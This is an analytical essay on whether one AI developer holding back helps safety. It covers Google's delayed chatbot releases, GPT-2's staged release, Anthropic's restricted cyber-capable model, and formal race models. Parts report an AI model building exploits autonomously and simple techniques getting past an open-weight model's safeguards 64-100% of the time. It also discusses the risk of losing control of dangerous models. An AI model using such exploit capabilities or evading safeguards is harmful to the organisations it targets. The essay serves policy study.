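# What Google's Abandoned Chatbot Restraint Implies About Unilateral Caution by AI Developers

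## What Google held back, and how the holding back ended

Modern chatbots run on large language models, neural networks that learn the patterns of language from enormous amounts of text and write replies by repeatedly predicting the next word. Most people first encountered this technology after 30 November 2022, when OpenAI, a San Francisco company, released its chatbot ChatGPT to the public on the web. By then, Google had kept its own working chatbots from the public for almost three years. It announced a public chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT's release.

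Google, a leading AI company, held back its chatbots, though its reasons are still disputed. This was a case of unilateral restraint, in which one developer holds back a system or slows its work without any promise that others will do the same. Any company that thinks its next model is risky has to decide whether waiting would make anyone safer or only let a competitor choose when such a model is released.

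### From Meena to Bard

*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, January 2020) presented Meena, a Google model with 2.6 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training), trained on 40 billion words of public social-media conversation. Human judges marked whether each reply was sensible and whether it was specific to the conversation. The average of the two scores was 79% for Meena, 86% for people and 56% for the best of the older chatbots in the comparison.

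Outsiders could read these results but not try the program. In *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, the blog post that accompanied the paper, Adiwardana and Luong (2020) gave safety and bias as the reasons for not offering a demonstration. They said Google might share the trained model with researchers "in the coming months" but named no test that it would have to pass first.

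Meena had begun as a side project of the engineer Daniel De Freitas, and the team wanted people to use it. The fullest history of their efforts is *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a Wall Street Journal report from March 2023 that Fox Business republished. The team proposed a limited release like that of OpenAI's GPT-2, which went to researchers before the general public. Gaurav Nemade, then a product manager on the project, told the Journal that Google's leadership refused because Meena fell short of the company's AI Principles on safety and fairness. Chief executive Sundar Pichai had announced those principles in 2018 as seven broad aims, including that AI should be "built and tested for safety".

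Noam Shazeer, a well-known Google researcher, then joined De Freitas. With more data and computing power, the project became LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications). At Google's annual conference in May 2021, Pichai played two recorded conversations in which LaMDA answered as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper aeroplane. The announcement, Google's *LaMDA*, again used the AI Principles as the test and again set no date or condition for release. De Freitas and Shazeer also tried to get LaMDA into Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used each month. The Assistant team ran experiments, but executives did not go as far as a public demonstration. Pichai asked the two researchers to stay but did not promise them a launch. They left in late 2021 and founded Character Technologies, which released chatbots to the public the following year.

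Google began giving outsiders limited access to LaMDA in 2022. In May it announced AI Test Kitchen, an app for trying the model. Thousands of employees had already tested LaMDA, Quartz reported, and Google planned to invite academics, researchers and policymakers next. On 25 August, according to SiliconANGLE (2022), Google began admitting small groups of people in the United States who had requested access. The app limited them to a few structured scenarios, and Google (2022) described techniques for keeping each conversation on its topic. Users rated replies as nice, offensive, off topic or untrue.

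ChatGPT arrived three months later as a free "research preview". OpenAI (2022) warned that it sometimes wrote plausible but wrong answers, followed harmful instructions or showed bias. Its popularity led people inside Google to question the company's caution. At a staff meeting in mid-December, an employee asked whether Google had missed an opportunity, "considering we've had LaMDA for a while", according to a CNBC account relayed by Entrepreneur. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, replied that Google had to act "more conservatively than a small startup". The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT* reports that both Pichai and Dean cited "reputational risk". According to Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots*, the worry was that a misbehaving chatbot would make people lose trust in Google's other products. Dean said that Google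 wanted to release language models in its products, but insisted on getting it right.

Google changed course about eight weeks after that meeting, following a reported "code red" inside the company (Bove, 2023, *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play*). In *An important next step on our AI journey*, Pichai (2023) announced that Bard was going to "trusted testers" at once and to the public within weeks. Bard ran on a smaller version of LaMDA, the model family Pichai had shown on stage in 2021. On 21 March, Google opened a waiting list in the United States and the United Kingdom. In *Try Bard and share your feedback*, Hsiao and Collins (2023) admitted that Bard could state falsehoods with confidence, and included an example in which it got a houseplant's scientific name wrong. Google capped the length of conversations to keep them on topic, but Bard still tended to invent facts,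 which had been one of the company's stated reasons for waiting.

### Release, development and publication

Google restrained the release of its systems but went on developing them and publishing about them. A company can stop any one of these activities and continue the others. Release means making a system available to people outside the company. Development means making systems more capable, chiefly by training larger models on more data with more computing power. Publication means publicly explaining how the systems work.

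In 2017 Google researchers openly published the Transformer, the network design that lets a model weigh the words of a passage against one another and that made very large language models practical. Google noted in its LaMDA announcement that OpenAI's GPT-3 used the same design. Shazeer told Axios HQ that a talk of his probably started OpenAI on its path, because people from OpenAI had come to hear it. Google published detailed papers even on the models it would not let anyone use. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) gave the number of layers, the size and make-up of the training data, the type and number of chips, and the length of the training run. Competitors could learn a good deal about building such a model without having access to it.

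Google continued development on a large scale. The biggest LaMDA model had 137 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as Meena, and was trained on 1.56 trillion words, nearly 40 times as many. Training took almost 58 days on 1,024 of Google's specialised chips. Other research groups at Google also used the model, including to write computer programs automatically (Cheng and Thoppilan, 2022, *LaMDA*).

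Google co-founder Sergey Brin qualified this picture in *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025), a talk at Stanford University. Looking back on the years after the Transformer paper, he conceded in a passage quoted by Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin* that Google had "messed up" by underinvesting and not taking the technology seriously enough. The company was also "too scared to bring it to people", he said, because chatbots say dumb things. Google therefore developed the technology more slowly than its money would have allowed. But Brin describes a misjudgement of the technology's value rather than a decision to slow down for safety.

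The restraint on release was also incomplete. Google Search had used transformer models for years to interpret queries and web pages, but Google did not offer the public an open-ended conversation with one. Because the restraint was so narrow, Google's experience is direct evidence only about withholding a release, which means keeping a finished or nearly finished system from the public while research on it continues. It is much weaker evidence about a company that stops training larger models or keeps its methods secret, because Google did neither.

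### The reasons given

Pichai returned to the subject in April 2026 on Cheeky Pint, a podcast hosted by Stripe co-founder John Collison. He said that LaMDA was already ChatGPT in conception, but that Google could not release it because the version he saw was "a lot more toxic" and no version had fully gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback. He gave the same reasons for the limits Google had placed on AI Test Kitchen. He added that Google, with its habits from search, perhaps held its products to a higher standard than other companies did.

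The technical part of this account fits the published record. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank alternative replies, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and further training pushes the chatbot towards replies that score well. Thoppilan and colleagues describe a lighter procedure for LaMDA. Crowdworkers labelled replies as safe or unsafe, and a classifier trained on the labels removed candidates it rated unsafe before the user saw an answer. LaMDA still scored below human level on safety and factual support.

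Bard's release is harder to reconcile with this account. If LaMDA was unfit for release in 2022, Google either improved it a great deal in a short time or accepted a lower standard. The company's explanation suggests that it at least partly lowered its standard. It told the Journal that, given all the excitement, it wanted testers to have Bard even if it was not perfect. Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom Google dismissed after he publicly claimed that LaMDA was sentient, gave a competing account of the spring of 2022. He said the company had considered releasing a version at its May conference but dropped the idea when his claims caused controversy inside Google.

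People who worked on the chatbots talk mostly about reputation. Shazeer told the investment firm a16z that large companies had "too much brand risk" ever to launch anything fun. Nemade told Kantrowitz in *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor* that leaders were always thinking about public relations and about Tay, a 2016 Microsoft chatbot that users quickly goaded into praising Hitler. Nemade is convinced that Google would have kept withholding the technology if OpenAI hadn't forced it to act. Pichai seems to disagree. On the podcast, he imagined a world in which Google shipped the product perhaps nine months later. All three spoke with hindsight, and Shazeer by then had a competing company to promote.

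Current and former employees told the Journal that executives also feared a public demonstration might hurt Google's search advertising business, which brought in most of the nearly $283 billion in revenue that its parent company, Alphabet, earned in 2022. A chatbot that answers a question in one paragraph also gives people less reason to visit the websites behind the answer, which threatened to worsen Google's already poor relations with publishers. Fortune (2023) argued that Google had more to lose than its competitors from wrong or ugly answers, since billions of people reach the internet through its search engine.

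*Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance* (Alba and Nylen, 2023) reports that the United States Department of Justice gave a commercial explanation for the delay in its antitrust case against Google. The department argued that Google had been far ahead and had waited for fear of losing its search monopoly. Its evidence included how quickly Google moved once Microsoft entered the contest. Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran Google Search, testified that releasing the technology had been "not quite yet responsible" because of errors and toxicity, and that Google was meanwhile "gradually developing it". Both sides were trying to win the case, and the department needed to show that Google had harmed consumers. Holding back a useful product would count as harm.

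These explanations overlap too much for outsiders to tell which one applies. A chatbot that insults people both hurts them and embarrasses its maker. A manager who blocks it to prevent the harm leaves much the same records as one who blocks it to prevent the embarrassment.

### Why the motive matters, and other limits

For some purposes, the dispute over Google's motives makes little difference. Users and competitors faced the same gap in the market whatever had caused it. De Freitas and Shazeer left because Google would not launch their work, and they would have been just as frustrated if every executive had been thinking only of safety. So withholding a product probably affects other people and companies in the same way whether the developer does it for profit or out of conscience.

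A commitment to safety is tested when keeping it becomes expensive, and before ChatGPT waiting may have cost Google very little. No competitor offered a comparable product to a mass public, advertising revenue kept coming in, and a launch risked a scandal. If Google waited only because it was profitable, it had no safety commitment to abandon, and its reversal is almost no evidence of how long a company with a real one would hold out. If it waited mainly out of concern about toxicity, the reversal is far more troubling, because that concern gave way in about ten weeks. Both explanations fit the known facts, so anyone who cites Google as proof that safety commitments collapse under competition is assuming the second.

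Even if Google's motive were settled, this would be only one case. We can't know what would have happened if Google had released Meena in 2020, or if OpenAI had not been there. Google was also unusual in having an enormous business to protect and enough researchers and computing power to answer a competitor within weeks. A smaller developer that waited might suffer more and recover more slowly.

Google had also never publicly committed to waiting. In its 2020 and 2021 posts, it discussed risks, principles and further work but set no threshold for LaMDA to meet and no earliest launch date, so releasing Bard broke no promise. A company that had announced such a threshold would have had to explain to employees, customers and perhaps regulators why it was launching without meeting it. Google's experience doesn't show how much that would have slowed the company down.

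Finally, the dangers at issue were modest. Cheng and Thoppilan say LaMDA's safety training was meant to prevent gore, slurs, hateful stereotypes and profanity. Its tendency to make things up was a separate problem. These failings can hurt people, but they are far from catastrophic. A company might stop holding back a chatbot that gives rude or mistaken replies and still refuse to release a model that could help someone build a weapon. But a model that powerful might also be harder to hold back, because it would be worth much more.

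## How much delay one developer's restraint can buy

A developer that holds back alone can delay public access to a technology only until another developer is able and willing to release something similar. If Google would otherwise have launched a chatbot in mid-2021, its restraint delayed public access by about a year and a half, until OpenAI launched one in November 2022. If OpenAI had already finished a chatbot by mid-2021, the same restraint might have delayed access by only a few weeks, though Google would have given up just as much.

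If five developers could each release a dangerous system, and each independently has an 80% chance of holding back, the probability that all five hold back is 0.8^5, or about 33%. If one of them becomes certain to hold back, that probability rises to 0.8^4, or about 41%. The chance that somebody releases the system therefore falls only from 67% to 59%.

One developer's extra restraint is likely to buy little delay, because the companies most likely to volunteer it are already cautious. Suppose four developers are each 95% likely to hold back, a fifth is only 30% likely to, and they decide independently. The chance that none of them releases is then 24%. That chance rises to only 26% if one of the four cautious developers becomes certain to hold back, but to 81% if the fifth does.

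The other calculation is of the time until the first release. Suppose every developer eventually releases, after an average of 60 months, and that its chance of releasing in any given month stays the same until it does (an exponential distribution). With n developers, the expected wait for the first release is 60/n months.

| Developers willing to release | Expected wait for the earliest release | Extra wait if one of them gives up |
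|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 months | 3 months |
| 4 | 15 months | 5 months |
| 3 | 20 months | 10 months |
| 2 | 30 months | 30 months |
| 1 | 60 months | no release at all |

So one developer giving up for good delays the earliest release ten times as much in a field of two as in a field of five. Most developers would not consider giving up for good, though. If one developer out of five instead waits six months and then rejoins the others, the earliest release is expected at about 13 months rather than 12. That developer had only about a one in five chance of being first, so its waiting usually changes nothing.

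Real developers aren't interchangeable like this. When one has a clear lead, its restraint delays the technology by the time the runner-up needs to catch up. Restraint by a company further back causes no delay unless those ahead hold back too.

### The unilateralist's curse

The same arithmetic is a problem even when everyone means well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine a group of N agents, any one of whom can take a step that affects everybody, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each agent will take the step only if she thinks it would do good overall. Nobody knows the step's true value, V*, so each agent relies on an estimate equal to V* plus her own random error.

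If V* is negative, the step is a bad idea, but an agent with a large enough positive error will think it a good one. If each agent makes that mistake with probability p, the probability that at least one of N agents makes it is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which approaches 1 as N grows. If V* is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, then p is about 16%. The chance that at least one agent takes the harmful step is then about 50% with four agents and 58% with five.

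In this model, nobody is greedy and the errors in their estimates average out to zero. The group still goes wrong because the most optimistic estimate determines what happens, even when the average estimate is sensible. Among AI developers, the one that most underestimates a danger can therefore decide for all of them when the public is exposed to it.

As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which an agent in this position makes herself less likely to act alone. She might talk to the others, defer to a majority vote or an existing law, or demand more evidence before acting. The reason to demand more evidence is that her decision makes a difference only if everybody else has declined to act, in which case her own estimate is probably too high. In one worked example, where true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, an agent should act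 only if her estimate exceeds 0.54 when there are two agents, or 1 when there are four. But this advice is for agents inclined to act. A developer that already holds back is following it, and can't follow it on its competitors' behalf.

The curse also applies only when the step really is harmful. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that many people who acted alone look good in retrospect, such as Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers. If releasing a chatbot in 2022 did more good than harm, then Google misjudged, and the public benefited because a second developer disagreed.

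Both earlier calculations and the curse assume that the agents' judgements are independent. AI developers read the same papers, hire one another's staff and run similar safety tests, so they will often be wrong together. At the extreme, five developers that always reach the same decision would all hold back with probability 80%, instead of 33% if they decided independently. But one developer's extra caution would not raise that 80%, because the other four would still go ahead together 20% of the time.

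Release dates aren't independent either. Cheaper chips and openly published methods help every developer get ready at about the same time, which brings release dates closer together and shortens the delay that the leader's restraint could cause. A release also prompts others, as ChatGPT's did with Bard. Holding back can also create a competitor, as Google's restraint did when De Freitas and Shazeer left to start their own company.

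In Bostrom and colleagues' model, agents act wrongly only through honest error. An AI developer also makes money from releasing, so self-interest presumably makes it more likely to release something harmful than error alone would.

### What Google's wait bought

Google's restraint probably accounts for only part of the 34 months between Meena's announcement and ChatGPT's release. It would account for all of them only if Google would otherwise have released Meena the day its paper appeared, and if the public would have got from Meena roughly what it later got from ChatGPT. Both are unlikely. Meena was a small model, and its published scores did not measure whether its replies were true.

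May 2021 is a better starting point for measuring the delay, because Pichai then had LaMDA conversations good enough to play on stage. ChatGPT came out 18 months later. Pichai would presumably shorten the estimate further, since he maintains that LaMDA was still too toxic to release in 2022. On Cheeky Pint, he also said that Google was already "figuring out how to get it out". If so, some of the 18 months went to ordinary product development that any launch would have required.

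His guess that Google might have shipped about nine months later is ambiguous, because he didn't say what he was counting from. Nine months after ChatGPT's release is the end of August 2023, which would mean that OpenAI cut Google's restraint short by nine months. But he had just been talking about the internal version that Lemoine was using in the spring of 2022, and nine months after that is around the start of 2023, when Google announced Bard anyway. On that reading, OpenAI brought Google's launch forward very little. Nemade, the former product manager, thinks Google would have gone on waiting indefinitely. A fair estimate of the delay that Google's restraint caused is between a few months and a year and a half, depending mostly on how fit for release one thinks LaMDA was.

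The wait could last that long because in 2020 hardly any companies had the money, chips and expertise to build such a system. By late 2022 at least three had a capable chatbot. Google was keeping its chatbot private, as Anthropic was with Claude, but OpenAI's release of ChatGPT was enough to end the restraint of both. Even OpenAI does not seem to have thought the date momentous. The investor Elad Gil, who co-hosted the Pichai interview, recalled ChatGPT as "a little bit of a buried launch" around Thanksgiving.

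It is unclear whether the delay made anyone safer. Google did safety work in the interval, including LaMDA's filter for unsafe replies and the trials in AI Test Kitchen. But Google would have had to do most of this work to launch at all, so the work is at least as likely to have caused the delay as to have resulted from it. By Pichai's account, Google also did not finish the work.

The best argument for the delay is that a Meena released in 2020, with no such filter and no training on human rankings, would probably have behaved worse than ChatGPT did. But schools, publishers and others that chatbots would soon affect could do little with the extra time, because Google gave them no chatbot to try and no release date to prepare for.

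### GPT-2: six months, then a copy

OpenAI had itself withheld a model before ChatGPT. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that wrote unusually fluent text. It published only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to produce misleading news, spam and impersonations. It then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model in November, almost nine months after the announcement.

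By then other people had built their own. In June, Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, said he had made a copy of the full-sized model and would publish it. He changed his mind after talking with OpenAI staff and others. In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently finished master's degrees at Brown University, published a copy that took about $50,000 of cloud computing. They argued that others could do the same, and that researchers needed large models to learn how to detect machine-written text.

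OpenAI's restraint thus delayed public access to such a model by about six months. For the remaining two and a half months, OpenAI withheld its model even though anyone could download a near equivalent. This closely matches the situation Bostrom and colleagues describe. Several people could release such a model, all of them had thought about the public good, and the more optimistic ones determined the outcome. Leahy did almost exactly what the principle of conformity recommends, and it made a difference of about two months.

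It is less clear that the six months prevented any harm. When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far, although smaller versions had been public since February. GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous. Staged release may still have helped researchers study the smaller models before the largest was released.

### Claude Mythos Preview: a head start for defenders

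Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview is a better test of what a delay can achieve, because the danger was more serious and Anthropic gave the extra time to people who could use it. Mythos Preview is very good at breaking into computers. It can find vulnerabilities (software flaws an attacker could use) and write exploits (code that takes advantage of those flaws). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic post (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), calls it the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own.

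Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but did not offer it to the public. It gave access to selected organisations, many of them through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could fix their software before attackers had anything similar. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) put the number of organisations at around 40 in early May. Anthropic expected another company to release a comparable model in six to 18 months.

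#### When rivals caught up

An early sign that this was too optimistic came from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. One of its tests is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in three of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders and there was no penalty for setting off alarms, so real targets may be harder. Within a month of the announcement, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed the same attack in two of ten attempts, Axios reported.

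Later results widened the gap again. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports six successes in ten for a newer version of Mythos Preview and three in ten for GPT-5.5. The newer version also completed a second simulation, which no model had done before. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index. It placed Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the earlier trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Epoch AI attributes the earlier apparent tie partly to testers using an early version of Mythos Preview and partly to tests too easy to separate the two models.

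Anthropic's technical lead over OpenAI was therefore perhaps four months, with a lot of uncertainty, and much of the ability appeared elsewhere within weeks. Attackers still didn't get it, because OpenAI put strict safeguards on the public versions of its models and offered versions with looser safeguards only to vetted defenders. If OpenAI had sold GPT-5.5 without safeguards, Anthropic's restraint would have delayed attackers' access to a model of that strength by less than a month. Anthropic also wasn't acting entirely on its own by then, since the White House had reportedly urged it not to widen access to Mythos.

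The barrier to public access had fallen by September at the latest, because the Chinese company Zhipu AI had released GLM-5.3 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. Their post presents GLM-5.3 as one of the comparable models Anthropic had been expecting, arriving a little over five months after Mythos Preview. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has an interest in drawing attention to Zhipu's lax safeguards, but the post also credits the model with helping defenders.

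GLM-5.3 may not fully match Mythos Preview. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Six to seven months before mid-September is February or March, shortly before Mythos Preview appeared. So the restraint of Anthropic and OpenAI together caused a delay of five months, perhaps somewhat more for the most advanced abilities. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber task a model could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, which makes five months about one doubling. Both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend.

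#### What defenders did with the time

Defenders found many flaws. Anthropic's late-May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the company and about 50 partners had already found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. TechBriefly (2026) adds that Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs and that Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser.

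It is hard to know how much of this required Mythos Preview. Epoch AI found that reports of serious vulnerabilities from 21 notable organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Project Glasswing also came with up to $100 million in credits for Anthropic's models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent that much on them. Other AI tools had already searched curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and Mythos Preview at first found one minor vulnerability in it and raised four false alarms.

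Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it, and fixes came much more slowly than discoveries. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined Anthropic's public ledger of its discoveries. On 2 November the total was 37,966 findings, of which Anthropic had published entries for 7,349 and marked 217 as fixed. In the previous two months it had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes.

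The figure of 217 almost certainly understates the repairs. Mozilla alone reported more than that, so the count seems to leave out much of what partners fixed in their own software. VulnCheck, a security company, has traced 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities to Anthropic's work. But repairs have been slow for everyone else. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that 4,866 confirmed flaws had been reported to the software's maintainers but still had no recorded fix. Many of these maintainers look after free, open-source programs.

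Anthropic also had a backlog by October, when it had found more than 29,000 possible vulnerabilities but had checked only about 6,000 by hand. It began sending unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them, leaving the maintainers to do the checking. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor.

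Five months therefore helped a company like Mozilla a lot, because it had engineers ready to repair its own product, but helped a volunteer with a queue of unverified reports much less. More time would have helped the volunteer, but so would more people to check and repair code, and Anthropic could pay for those people without asking any competitor to wait.

### Six weeks of training, two or three days of delay

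Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all withheld releases in these cases while their research went on. In November 2026 Anthropic slowed development instead. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that advance its models' abilities to projects that included alignment, which means making models behave as their developers intend.

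*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That comparison is a fair measure of what Anthropic might lose, but it is little help in predicting when dangerous abilities will arrive, since another company a few months behind will develop them anyway.

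The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, tried to estimate the effect on that date. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives a median delay of two to three days, but thinks the model behind this estimate makes it slightly too low. A six-week postponement has such a small effect partly because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. Its staff can keep improving their methods and its existing models, and apply what they learn to the postponed run.

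According to the same model, a shorter wait before using new AI systems to develop others would slow progress more than the training delay. Anthropic has said it will experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model this way. Lifland estimates that doing so throughout the period in which AI rapidly speeds up AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Unlike the one-time training delay, the 14-day wait would recur with each new model, interrupting the process by which each generation helps to build the next.

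These figures are medians from very wide ranges, and they come from people who want AI companies to slow down far more than Anthropic has. Those people have no obvious reason to exaggerate the effect of such a small step, and some reason to understate it. Even if the true figure were five times as large, the delay would be about two weeks.

However, Amodei said Anthropic's delay was to improve the next model's alignment and the security of its weights (its parameters). Anthropic didn't present it mainly as a way to postpone dangerous AI for the world. Security also affects how early a model might be released, because anyone who steals the weights of a withheld model can release it and is less likely to hold back. Six weeks of good security work could protect a later decision to withhold a model for much longer than six weeks.

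### One developer's harm and everyone's

Unilateral restraint reliably prevents harm from the developer's own product. In 2021, LaMDA could not insult members of the public because they had no access to it. Whether restraint also reduces total harm depends a great deal on the kind of harm.

Some harms grow with the number of users. A chatbot that invents medical advice, for example, hurts people roughly in proportion to how many ask it. A company that withholds such a chatbot reduces total harm if its would-be users go without one. If they use a competitor's chatbot instead, the result depends on whether that one is better or worse, and the competitor may well be careless.

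Other harms need only one source. A criminal who wants a tool for breaking into hospitals will choose whichever model has the weakest safeguards. Fasano and colleagues report that the techniques that got past GLM-5.3's safeguards failed against the Claude models they tested with safeguards on. That is good evidence that Anthropic can stop people from misusing Claude in this way, but Claude's safeguards do little to protect a hospital whose attacker has downloaded GLM-5.3. The earliest-release arithmetic applies almost in full to this kind of harm, but the date that matters is that of the earliest release without effective safeguards.

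Accidents during development are different because each developer adds its own risk. Suppose each of five companies has an independent 5% chance of losing control of a dangerous model while building it. The chance of at least one such accident is about 23%. If one company stops, the chance falls to about 19%, so that company has removed nearly a fifth of the risk whatever the others release, as long as they don't speed up in response. This is the strongest argument for one company to slow development on its own. It doesn't apply to withholding a finished product, because by then the developer has already run the risk of building it.

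Amodei (2026) believes that one company can also reduce the harm that others do. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that a safer practice is workable and attracts employees and customers with it, which pushes competitors to copy it. His evidence is mostly his own experience of recruiting. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices drew them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in a practice after a few people do this. If he is right, counting days of delay misses part of what restraint can do. But he also concedes that this works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

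## How rivals respond when one developer slows down

When one developer slows down, its rivals can slow down too, carry on as before or speed up. A rival might slow down because coming second looks less dangerous, or speed up because first place has become easier to win. If rivals speed up enough, one company's caution could increase the total danger.

Companies have rarely slowed their own AI development, so most of the evidence comes from mathematical models. In these models, each developer makes the choice that serves it best given what its rivals are doing, which is called its best response. The models' predictions about restraint differ, mainly because they are based on different assumptions about where the danger comes from and what a developer loses by coming second.

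### How much safety a lead can pay for

Much of this work goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. Teams also feel some degree of enmity, e, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who succeeds, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

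Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and a maximum of μ. Each of n teams then chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), where e is the enmity between teams, or complete safety if the result exceeds 1. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance rises to 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams choose complete safety, and the chance of disaster with five teams falls to 60%.

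Restraint is easier to study in another version of the model, where teams know one another's capabilities. The most capable team wins, but the size of its lead limits how safe it can be. If it leads by Δ, it chooses a safety level of Δ/e. If it were any safer, the runner-up would have reason to cut its own precautions and overtake it. With a lead of 0.2 and e = 1, the winner's safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%.

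Armstrong and colleagues don't ask what happens if the leader commits to more safety than this, but the answer follows from their assumptions. With the same lead of 0.2 and a single rival, if the leader commits to a safety level of 0.3, the rival can win with a level just under 0.1, and the danger rises to about 90%. If the leader commits to complete safety, the rival can win with a level just under 0.8, and the danger falls to about 20%. The leader loses the race in both cases, but the rival has to be reckless to win only when the leader's restraint is small.

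### What a month of delay is worth

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to calculate how much rivals would slow down if one developer did. Gan models three developers during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

Each developer divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. Gan fixes the safety share at 5%, so a developer that cuts capability research uses the computing power it frees up to serve customers rather than to improve safety. Delay can still reduce danger because safety knowledge builds up month by month however fast capabilities advance, so a slower developer reaches each level of capability knowing more about how to control it. It is also exposed to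 each level's dangers for longer, but in Gan's main example the extra knowledge matters more.

At full speed, each developer puts half its computing power into capability research. The takeoff then lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in a catastrophe that destroys the value of all three companies.

Gan adds up the danger over the whole takeoff as a cumulative hazard, H. The probability of catastrophe is then 1 − e^(−H), where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718, so an H of 1.39 corresponds to a 75% probability. The "value of a month", V, is how much H falls when all the developers take one month longer. If V is 8.3%, H falls by 0.083, which would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%.

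When a developer takes a month longer and its rivals don't, its profits arrive later, which Gan counts as a loss of r = 0.25% a month, the discount rate. The developer is also less likely to win a commercial prize, such as market leadership. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ measures how strongly the contest rewards speed. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a year's head start multiplies the odds by about 2.5.

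When three developers are level, each has a one in three chance of the prize. Arriving one month before the others raises that chance to about 35%. Gan assumes that the prize makes up half of the total value at stake (π = 0.5) and that the companies keep the other half whether or not they win. A month's head start is therefore worth 2.5% of the total value a developer expects to have. Earlier profits add 0.25%, so a month of delay reduces that total by 2.75%.

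In return, the developer gets only a third of V, because it has made only one of the three programmes safer. It therefore accepts the delay only if V/3 is at least 2.75%, so V must be at least 8.25%, which Gan rounds to 8.3%. For any number of developers, N, racing stops where

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

With three developers, the right-hand side is 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5, or 0.75% + 7.5%.

A common rule limits every developer at once, so each gets the safety benefit of all three slowing down in return for one month of its own delay. Nobody falls behind, so nobody's chance of the prize changes. The only remaining drawback is that profits come later, so the condition becomes V = r, or 0.25% a month. A developer on its own therefore requires 33 times as much safety from a month of delay as the three would require together.

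In Gan's example, the common rule that maximizes the companies' joint profits would cut capability research from 50% of computing power to 0.06%. The takeoff would last 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe would be 6%. This 800-fold cut makes the takeoff less than four times as long because computing power doubles every six months in the model, and using four times as much of it only doubles the speed of research.

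### One developer slows and two carry on

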